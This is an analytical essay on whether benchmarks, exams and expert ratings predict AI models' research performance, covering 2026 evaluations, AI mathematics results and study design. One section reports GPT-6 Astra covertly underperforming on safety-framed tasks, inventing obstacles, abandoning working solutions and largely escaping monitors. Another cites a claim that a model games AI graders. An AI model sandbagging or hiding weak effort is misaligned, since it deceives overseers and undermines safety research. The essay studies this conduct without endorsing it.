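Epoch AI ran the test again in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 top the ECI with roughly equal scores, but on the work tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%.

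Luck probably doesn't explain a gap that large, although the test is small. Suppose that November's test had 11 tasks, as October's did, and that the gap between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average gap is then 20/√11 ≈ 6 points, and 17 points is nearly three times that. If the standard deviation is 30 points, the standard error is 9 points and the evidence is only borderline.

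If the tasks and grading stayed the same between the two tests, Anthropic's new model scored 17 points higher than its predecessor, while OpenAI's scored no higher than its own. Anyone using the index to forecast performance on this work would have expected the two new models to do about equally well.

Hong also reports that, in the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to review their own work would have been little help. But two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, a more clearly defined job.

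GDPx, a different test of professional work, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and AI research. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. A model's rank therefore depends on which profession's work is tested, and success at "real work", like success at exams, is not a single criterion.

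Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suggests one reason why this model might do worse at Epoch AI than its benchmark scores imply. He thinks it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly. Such a model would do worse when colleagues grade its work by hand. This is a commentator's impression, but Epoch AI could check it by having an AI grade the same work and comparing the two sets of grades.

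### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI can study far more work than Epoch AI because its researchers hand tasks to agents all day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the company's November figures. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

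AI agents' success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs but a 75% failure rate for complex code that runs finished models for users. A single overall success rate, like a benchmark average, would hide that difference.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explained how the company estimated similar success rates. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes and grouped the rest by how long it estimated a person would need. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so counting only unaided successes is a much stricter standard.

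Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose 40 of every 100 tasks have an unclear outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the other 60, or about 28 tasks. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 28%, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 68%, if they all succeeded. It is presumably well inside that range, but researchers may be more likely to abandon a task without comment when the agent has done badly.

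Changes in what people delegate are harder to deal with. Imagine that researchers delegate only two kinds of work, and that agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, the overall rate is

0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% ≈ 36%

If its share rises to 60%, the overall rate rises to 57%, even though the agents haven't improved at either kind of work. The bias can also hide improvement, because researchers who trust a better model may give it harder tasks, and its success rate could then stay flat or fall.

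The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks at OpenAI changed, so better models and better delegation could both explain the doubling. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this problem, but two tasks that each take three hours can still be very different. OpenAI could get closer to an answer by giving the March tasks to the October models.

The success rates also exclude the work that researchers do themselves. According to OpenAI, very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

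OpenAI calls a system it has built an "automated research intern", meaning that it can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Good human interns often become good researchers, partly because they learn from the people around them and take on vaguer problems each year. A model with fixed weights doesn't develop that way, so its success as an intern is weaker evidence that it could do a researcher's job.

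Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The 26% and 46% figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which company's models are better at research.

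### How much faster research goes

A laboratory could also judge a model by how much it speeds up research. In an assessment of Anthropic published in November, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the company's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

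Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better models come from better methods and from more computing power for training, so if only the methods are improving faster, they must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra assumes a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better methods in turn requires both labour L and computing power for experiments K. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement R is

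R = √(L × K)

With K unchanged, doubling R takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the square root, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.7, the required increase in labour before allowing for harder ideas would be about 2.7 to 4.8 times, not 4 to 9. METR's assessment also wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

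This measure also may not be independent of the benchmark scores it is meant to check. According to Cotra, the published measurement of Anthropic's progress is an internal version of the ECI, which combines benchmark scores. If a company's training raises benchmark scores faster than its models' real abilities, its research will seem to be speeding up more than it is.

OpenAI's researchers value their agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to leading agents. But the choice was hypothetical, and it concerned agents that people supervise, which may be very useful even if they fail at most tasks on their own.

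### Expert ratings of ideas

A research idea can take months to carry out, so supervisors and funders often have to judge it before anyone has tried it. Their ratings are also a predictor, and they seem much closer to research than exam scores do.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether expert ratings of research ideas predict how well the ideas turn out when carried out. In earlier work, experts had rated ideas written by a language model as more novel than ideas written by other experts. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from one of the two sources, spent more than 100 hours on it, and wrote a four-page paper on the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

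Ratings fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality). The model's ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas ended up ahead on many measures. The researchers received ideas at random, so differences in their skill are unlikely to explain this.

Part of the drop may come from the way people and models choose ideas. A model can generate many candidates and keep the one that looks best, which tends to look better than it is. Suppose an idea's rating is its true quality plus an unrelated error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of 100 ideas will have an average rating of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8, so its rating should drop by about 1.8 once someone carries it out. If a person picks the best of three ideas, the average rating is 1.2 and the average quality is 0.6, so the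 rating should drop by about 0.6.

In that example, the winner from the larger set is still the better idea. Selection can explain why the ratings of the model's ideas fell further, but not why people's ideas overtook them. That could happen only if the model's candidates were worse on average, or if the experts overrated its ideas for some other reason, such as fluent writing. Either way, a laboratory that used the early ratings to decide whether to get its ideas from a model or a person could have chosen wrongly.

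The ideas in that study came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than two years old. In more recent interviews by OpenAI, its staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI presumably used those insights because they worked. The interviewees still criticised the agents' research judgement, and Hong and colleagues likewise found that models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

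### Effort that depends on the purpose of the task

Tests of human ability rely on people trying. Candidates usually try in an exam that affects their future, and employers assume that they will put similar effort into the job. Psychologists know that this assumption can be wrong, and distinguish maximum performance from typical performance. But employers can read references, and colleagues notice lazy employees, who tend to be lazy about many things.

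GPT-6 Astra's effort seems to depend on what the work is for. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI describes giving it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as capabilities research, which aims to make models more able. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety tasks and about 16% in the capabilities tasks, and didn't say that it was doing worse work. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

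An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so the safety framing didn't simply make the tasks harder. The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI accepts that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. It would also have been easier to allow for in a forecast, because a hidden refusal looks just like a lack of ability.

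Suppose a laboratory uses only tasks framed as capabilities research and finds that models with Astra's test score complete 16% of such items. If it applies that figure to safety research, its forecast will be 60% too high. Lowering every forecast by the same proportion would fix this only if all models held back equally, and Sol didn't. If Sol completed 12% under both descriptions (an invented figure), Astra would be the better choice for capabilities research, at 16%, and the worse one for safety research, at 10%, so a single test score couldn't rank them correctly for both.

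The same behaviour could mislead anyone checking whether a test predicts research performance. Astra's high scores and poor safety work would make the test look like a bad measure of ability, even if it measured ability perfectly. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so searching the records for signs of low effort wouldn't reliably correct the data. Because the gap also grew during reinforcement learning, a forecast checked on an early version of a model may fail for the released one. OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause, so it can't yet predict which future models will behave this way or which other purposes will make them hold back.

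## Mathematics, where contest success was followed by research results

Mathematics is the strongest case that a predictor of human research talent can also work for AI. Olympiad scores help predict which teenagers will do good research. AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics within 16 months of reaching gold-level Olympiad scores.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

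In July 2025, internal models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Litt (2026) recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* that two years earlier, AI systems couldn't reliably add two numbers.

Progress was just as fast on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Tier 4 consists of very difficult problems that mathematicians have already solved. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% on a revised version.

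The first and last of these scores aren't strictly comparable, because the revision corrected 135 problems across all tiers and removed 12. Digital Applied (2026) notes that all scores rose while the ranking of models stayed similar. According to systems-analysis.ru, the new Tier 4 has 43 problems, and the main scores use only the 41 private ones, so Astra's 97.6% means that it solved 40 of them.

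OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so contamination is possible. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen. If leaked answers had been the main reason for its score, it should have done better on the 28 than on the 20.

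Results on open problems came in quick succession from the summer of 2026:

- **August:** OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One concerns networks in which every pair of points is joined by a line in one of k colours. A network with enough points must contain a triangle of a single colour, and OpenAI's model proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially with k.
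- **September:** OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.
- **October:** OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on hundreds of open problems.
- **November:** Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

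Some experts had expected much less. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* (2026) reports that Litt conceded a bet that AI wouldn't write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), Goldberg admits to not believing that models could solve major problems until seeing it happen at the end of July. Anyone who took the 2025 gold medals as a sign that research results would follow made a better forecast.

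### Many things changed besides contest skill

Contest success came before research results across successive generations of models, which tend to improve at almost everything. Law exam scores also rose before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved, but that doesn't make them a predictor of the result. The order of events therefore can't show that contest scores identify which of two models from the same month will do better research.

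Later systems also had far more working time than Olympiad contestants, who get nine hours. About 10,000 AI agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or roughly a century of work for a single agent working nonstop.

Some of the systems had expert help too. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, though Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge had also worked with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster on a related result about fluids. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, notes that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

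Large budgets and expert guidance aren't always necessary, though. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent produced almost all the October results from a single prompt. Most took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

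The October release is also unusual because OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the number at about 4,000, and OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups, a success rate of roughly 9%. That is very high for open problems, but nobody could have predicted it from a gold medal, which would have been equally consistent with 1% or 50%.

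A few models from about the same time have both a Tier 4 score and a score on *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which agents carry out follow-up studies for scientists:

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research conditions met in *Into the Unknown* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 66.8% |

The correlation is 0.90, which is encouraging because most of those studies weren't in pure mathematics. But with four models, the 95% interval runs from −0.46 to almost 1, and Astra graded the research itself. Other results in OpenAI's comparison are less encouraging. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have the same Tier 4 score, but Fable 5 scored 21.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a benchmark of scientific work.

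A proper test of the predictor would give several models released at about the same time a set of new contest problems, and then the same list of open problems. Every model would need the same harness and budget, and none could have expert help. The contest would also have to be hard enough to separate the models, and Tier 4 no longer separates the top ones.

The list of open problems would have to be long. If one model can solve 9% of them and another 12%, it takes about 800 problems for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. OpenAI's list of 4,000 would be long enough, although the solutions it has published could now leak into training data. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI would let mathematicians tackle thousands of problems at once and study the results statistically. Outsiders could compare rival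 models this way only if laboratories disclosed their prompts and computing costs. *Openai Mathematics release spans 722 manuscripts across 372 families* (Shaw, 2026) reports that an advisory group called AGMAI wants them to do so.

### Why proofs make transfer easier

In both an Olympiad solution and a research proof, every step must follow from the ones before. If the proof is written in a language such as Lean, a computer can check this. A developer can therefore use the same method for school contests and research, having a model attempt a huge number of problems and rewarding the proofs that pass. A model trained to do well in one will probably improve at the other.

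The check is just as useful when the model is working on an open problem. Suppose each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof. Out of 10,000 attempts, about ten will be correct, and Lean can identify them. Without Lean, somebody would typically have to read hundreds of plausible but wrong proofs before reaching a correct one. Goldberg gives an example of the kind of prompt that models now use to solve some difficult problems. In it, the user tells the model to keep trying, check its results carefully and build a Lean certificate.

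The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written as 17 million lines of Lean, and the language's community certified it the next day. Few mathematicians could have checked an argument that long by hand. But the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, found that only about 45% of the October papers included code that a computer could check. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, a day after posting them.

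Checkability doesn't make models equally good at all of mathematics. In August, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were solved with counterexamples, which show a general claim to be false. Gowers also argued that if models were better than people at every part of mathematics, their speed would already have produced a flood of results. Both observations were soon out of date, as Gowers expected they might be. The October release looked very much like a flood, and the Riemann hypothesis required a proof instead of a counterexample.

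A proof checker also can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. Litt points out that a computer could start from the axioms of mathematics and derive valid theorems forever, whether or not they were meaningful. Mathematicians have already identified the famous problems as worth solving. They have agreed for more than a century that the Riemann hypothesis matters, and anyone can look up its exact statement.

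Machine learning research has few questions like that. Whether a new training method is better may depend on the size of the model and the data, so no program can settle it for every case. Each attempt may also need a long run on expensive chips, which rules out trying 10,000 ideas and keeping the one that works. Epoch AI names cost and realism as the two main obstacles to benchmarks of AI research. Realism is difficult because the most important work takes place inside companies that outsiders can't observe.

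The two kinds of skill can differ widely in the same model. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of 41 Tier 4 problems, but when it ran the pilot experiment at Epoch AI, it mistook its own token limit for a finding about other models. A proof with a comparable mistake would have failed the check.

Even in mathematics, proving things is only part of the work. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive, although it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. Other parts of the job, such as thinking of theorems and reorganising the argument, haven't sped up as much. If AI did its share instantly and left the rest unchanged, a 50% gain would mean its share had been a third of the work.

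### Theoretical computer science

The case for treating mathematics as special would be stronger if AI succeeded only on contest-like problems, or only when experts supplied the main idea. In October, a report by the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body, listed providing key ideas among the tasks for which human expertise would remain essential (quoted in Tao, 2026, *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*). Within weeks, a counterexample to this claim appeared in theoretical computer science, which uses proofs to study what computers can do and how fast.

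If a company wants to connect a thousand towns by cable and knows the cost of every possible link, the cheapest set of links that connects them all is called a *minimum spanning tree*. For decades, researchers had looked for a method that always finds it in time proportional to the number of possible links, without random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted one on November 23, having verified, simplified and clarified the result. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that they said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra.

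This is better evidence of research ability than another solved contest problem, because the model had to invent a procedure, not just decide whether a statement was true. It also counts against the view that experts must provide the key ideas. Goldberg, whose field borders on theoretical computer science, had also tried and failed to solve some of the problems that models have since solved from a single prompt.

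However, theoretical computer science has the same advantage as mathematics, since researchers can prove that an algorithm is correct and fast. The question was also famous before anyone gave it to a model. So the result extends the evidence for transfer to a subject closer to machine learning, but not to research that depends on experiments or on finding the right question.

It is less clear how original the ideas are. In August, Epoch AI had the impression that mathematicians saw AI's insights so far as the sort that people regularly have. An idea that experts had missed for decades may be an exception, or it may combine familiar steps that nobody had thought to put together.

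### Whether solving problems is the right criterion

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration questioning what all these results measure (full text in Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

The signatories' argument closely resembles the one about exams. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight because it required new methods. Other mathematicians then studied and simplified those methods until students could learn them from a textbook. AI companies can now produce the solution without the rest of this process, and often announce it before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited earlier work. The signatories fear that mass-produced answers could damage the process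 that made the problems valuable.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they may ask the wrong questions, even if a machine answers them perfectly.

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, declined. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who work on problems to gain understanding to those who seek understanding so they can solve problems. Gowers belongs to the second group and doesn't want to tell its members that their attitude is wrong.

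Two further replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians rely on the classification of finite simple groups, for example, even though it fills thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have long rewarded people for how many papers they publish. András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), thinks the goal should be to increase public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries.

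The dispute matters for forecasting because a predictor can work for one definition of research success and fail for another. Models that excel at contests have been followed by models that excel at research, if success means proving open problems. There is much less evidence of this if success means developing theories and asking good questions. Litt thinks current systems are arguably worse than people at both of these, though he advises universities not to plan around a weakness that may soon disappear.

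AI is also making publication records a less reliable measure of human research ability. The Olympiad study judged former contestants partly by their publications and citations, which made sense when a paper was good evidence of what its author could do. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reports that models can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no help. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that universities stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability and rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring mathematicians.

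## How to validate a predictor on AI systems themselves

A laboratory can give a model both the exam and research tasks within weeks, and repeat the study whenever new models come out, whereas Agarwal and Gaule had to wait decades to see what Olympiad contestants achieved. Existing studies are incomplete. Epoch AI graded real work but compared only six models, and Ruan and colleagues tested their formula on a stronger model but not on research.

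### Designing the study

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a science exam can help it choose a model for machine learning research. It could compare the models' exam scores with their performance on 40 tasks from the work its researchers did last quarter, drawn at random so that nobody can favour tasks that are easy to grade. Some should be safety research, because GPT-6 Astra did worse work when a task had that purpose. Researchers would then grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

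If the graders disagree too much, no test can predict their grades. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) addressed this problem for AI safety research proposals, whose quality is very hard to grade. Four researchers scored each set of proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The two pairs agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time before the discussion. Afterwards they agreed 68% of the time, counting only judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. Keeping only comparisons with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale raised the figure to 77%, but left just 92 comparisons and removed the close calls, which research managers also have to make.

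The models should all come from the same few months, because a mix of generations would make almost any test look predictive. They should also come from as many developers as possible, with one version of each. Every model should get the same harness, tools and budget. The budget can be equal in money or in time, and a cheap model may get ten attempts for the price of one by another model. The laboratory should use whichever limit it will face in practice. If it plans to train the chosen model further, it should also give every model equal preparation before the exam.

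The laboratory records the exam scores and the forecasts they imply before anyone runs the research tasks. Otherwise it could try many exams and report only the one that fit best. With ten models and twenty independent exams that have no predictive value, the best exam would typically correlate with research success at about 0.6 by chance.

Each model then does each task several times. Ten models doing 40 tasks five times each would produce 2,000 pieces of work. Grading them at half an hour each would take one person about six months, which is probably the main reason such studies are rare.

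If the forecasts do well, the laboratory applies the formula unchanged to the next quarter's models. It also checks whether the formula works for a developer whose models were not used to estimate it, for example by estimating the formula without Anthropic's models and then forecasting how those models perform.

### What would count as failure

The exam has to pick a better model than methods that take less work. Suppose the best of the ten models completes 60% of the tasks and the average model completes 45%, so a model picked at random falls 15 points short of the best on average. If the model with the highest exam score completes 58%, it falls only 2 points short. But if the model with the highest ECI score completes 59%, the laboratory could have skipped the exam and used the published index.

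One good choice could be luck, so the laboratory should compare the methods over several quarters. The exam fails if its forecasts are no more accurate than those from the ECI and release date, or if they stop working for later models or a new developer's models. The laboratory should write these rules down in advance, along with how much more accurate the forecasts must be for the exam to be worth running.

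A wide interval is inconclusive and doesn't show that the predictor failed. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but four such studies from successive quarters could be combined, with each comparing only models from its own period. This would narrow the interval about as much as testing 30 models at once.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

A laboratory often wants to know whether a model can do one specific task, and an exam average gives little information about that. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Most cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, or fields of knowledge. Two cover other sources of difficulty, such as how much work a question takes.

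An AI model follows a written guide to rate how much each question demands on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. A tested model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2.

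Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to turn a question's ratings, plus a rating of how hard its answer is to guess, into a chance of success. They judged the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher chance to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a language model to forecast success from the text of the question:

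| The forecast covers | AUROC from demand ratings | AUROC from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy in forecasting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That figure seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which was measured on familiar tasks and is not the share of forecasts that were correct.

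The method can profile a single new model without comparing it with others, which helps when there are few models to study. But it forecasts which questions a model will get right, not which of two models will do better research. Few of the questions were very hard, and little of the work required an agent. To forecast how well a model will do research, someone would have to rate real research tasks, probably with extra scales for skills such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.

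### Separating size from ability

A general factor across models may partly reflect their size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, proposes a *structured capabilities model* that separates size, ability and measurement error. It takes benchmark scores and parameter counts, and estimates several abilities for each model:

ability = w × log(size) + the model's own deviation

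score = Σ (loading × ability) + measurement error

The sum runs over the abilities, and w is how strongly an ability depends on size. Kearns first transforms the scores so they can follow an S-shaped curve.

Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard, withholding one set at a time and estimating five abilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between those abilities and scores on the withheld set, using the 80% of models that scored lowest on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. This resembles forecasting the performance of strong models from weaker ones.

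The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components (the method Ruan and colleagues used) and 3.56 for size alone. Both more complex methods had lower error than size alone on all 19 sets. The difference between these two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and 70% of it came from a single set of puzzles.

Kearns concludes that the general factor mostly reflects model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. The new statistical model, which transforms the scores and adjusts for size, split most of that between two factors, with 41% and 36%. But transforming the scores without adjusting for size gave almost the same split, so the transformation seems to have broken up the factor. Adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between puzzle sets only from 0.64 to 0.48. AI models of the same size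 therefore still seem to differ in something general.

The method can't yet forecast most leading models, because their developers don't publish parameter counts.

### Sampling the work itself

Neither study tested its method on research. A work sample requires much less extrapolation, because the model does part of the job, as applicants did in Anthropic's hiring test. The difficulty is choosing a part that represents the rest.

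Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company to choose from, in six categories. They are more specific than the tasks in O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs, where a computer scientist's tasks are as vague as analysing problems that involve hardware and software. One of Epoch AI's categories covers running things, and includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large groups of chips working. Epoch AI splits a task in two if AI would probably take over the parts at very different times.

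Epoch AI also rates how far AI already automates each task, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it with little or no help). It calls these ratings subjective. A laboratory could instead measure models' success rate on tasks drawn from every category, then calculate an overall rate by weighting each category by how much time researchers spend on it.

Epoch AI hasn't measured how well such a sample of tasks would forecast research performance. A small sample would give an imprecise estimate. If a model succeeds at 15 of 30 tasks, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 32% to 68%. The task list could also become a poor guide if AI systems do research differently from people. For example, they may not need to write memos for one another.

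### Placing models on a scale of human expertise

A laboratory deciding whether to give a model an expert's work needs to compare the model with experts as well as with other models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, puts models and benchmarks on one scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds groups of people to that scale by treating each group as another model. Average people score 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 2.54, the same as domain experts, and GPT-5 scores 2.81.

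This requires the same tasks to be hard for people and models. The lab removed 8 of 38 benchmarks because they were easy for people and hard for models. With all 38 included, average people ranked above domain experts.

The formula behind the scale explains how this can happen. If the slope is 1 and average people score 90% on a common-sense test, rated at difficulty 2 because models find it hard, their estimated capability is 2 + ln(0.9/0.1) = 4.2. If experts score 70% on a science test with a difficulty of 2.5, their estimate is 2.5 + ln(0.7/0.3) = 3.3. The experts would presumably also do well on the common-sense test, but their estimate is lower because they never took it.

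Removing the benchmarks that don't fit puts the groups of people back in the expected order, but it also removes the evidence against a single scale. Most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits and incentives. The lab accepts that a model at "domain expert" level can't necessarily replace an expert. A commenter on its post objected that the group names obscure this, since average people and experts are all still employable.

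### Research taste in human standard deviations

Some forecasts of AI progress measure research judgement on a human scale. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines *research taste* as how good an AI is at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. One of its milestones is an AI with the taste of the best human researcher. A later one is an AI whose taste exceeds the best researcher's by twice as much as the best researcher's exceeds the median.

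The model measures taste in human standard deviations. It places a top researcher 3.1 standard deviations above the median and assumes that this person gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. At z standard deviations above the median, the multiplier is

3.7^(z/3.1)

At the later milestone, z is 3.1 + 6.2 = 9.3 and the multiplier is 3.7³, or about 51, before the model applies an upper limit. No person is near 9.3 standard deviations above the median, so we can't use human data to check whether the formula still holds there.

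The forecast also assumes that AI judgement varies along the same scale as people's and improves steadily as models become generally more capable. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

Baig and colleagues collected proposals that allow a rough check. They estimate that a researcher picks the preferred proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the best models on general agent benchmarks. With 92 comparisons, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, which is too much to rank the three models. But the results suggest that taste can lag well behind general ability.

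A model can agree with experts and still be wrong. Si and colleagues found that highly rated ideas lost their lead in practice. A better test of taste would be to have models and researchers predict which of two experiments will succeed, and then run both.

### Objections to the whole approach

Developers can train a model for work samples as easily as for exams. This does little harm if the training makes the model better at the work itself, but it makes scores misleading if the sample is narrow or the model learns to produce whatever the grader rewards. Drawing new, secret tasks from recent work for each test and having people grade them would make both problems less likely, but would be expensive.

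A more serious worry is that a validated predictor may stop working when training methods change. The demand ratings of Zhou and colleagues illustrate the risk. Their AUROC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1, which reasons at length, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models. Even so, anyone who had checked the method only on models like GPT-4o would have trusted it too much for o1. Laboratories should therefore repeat a small version of the validation study with each new generation of models.

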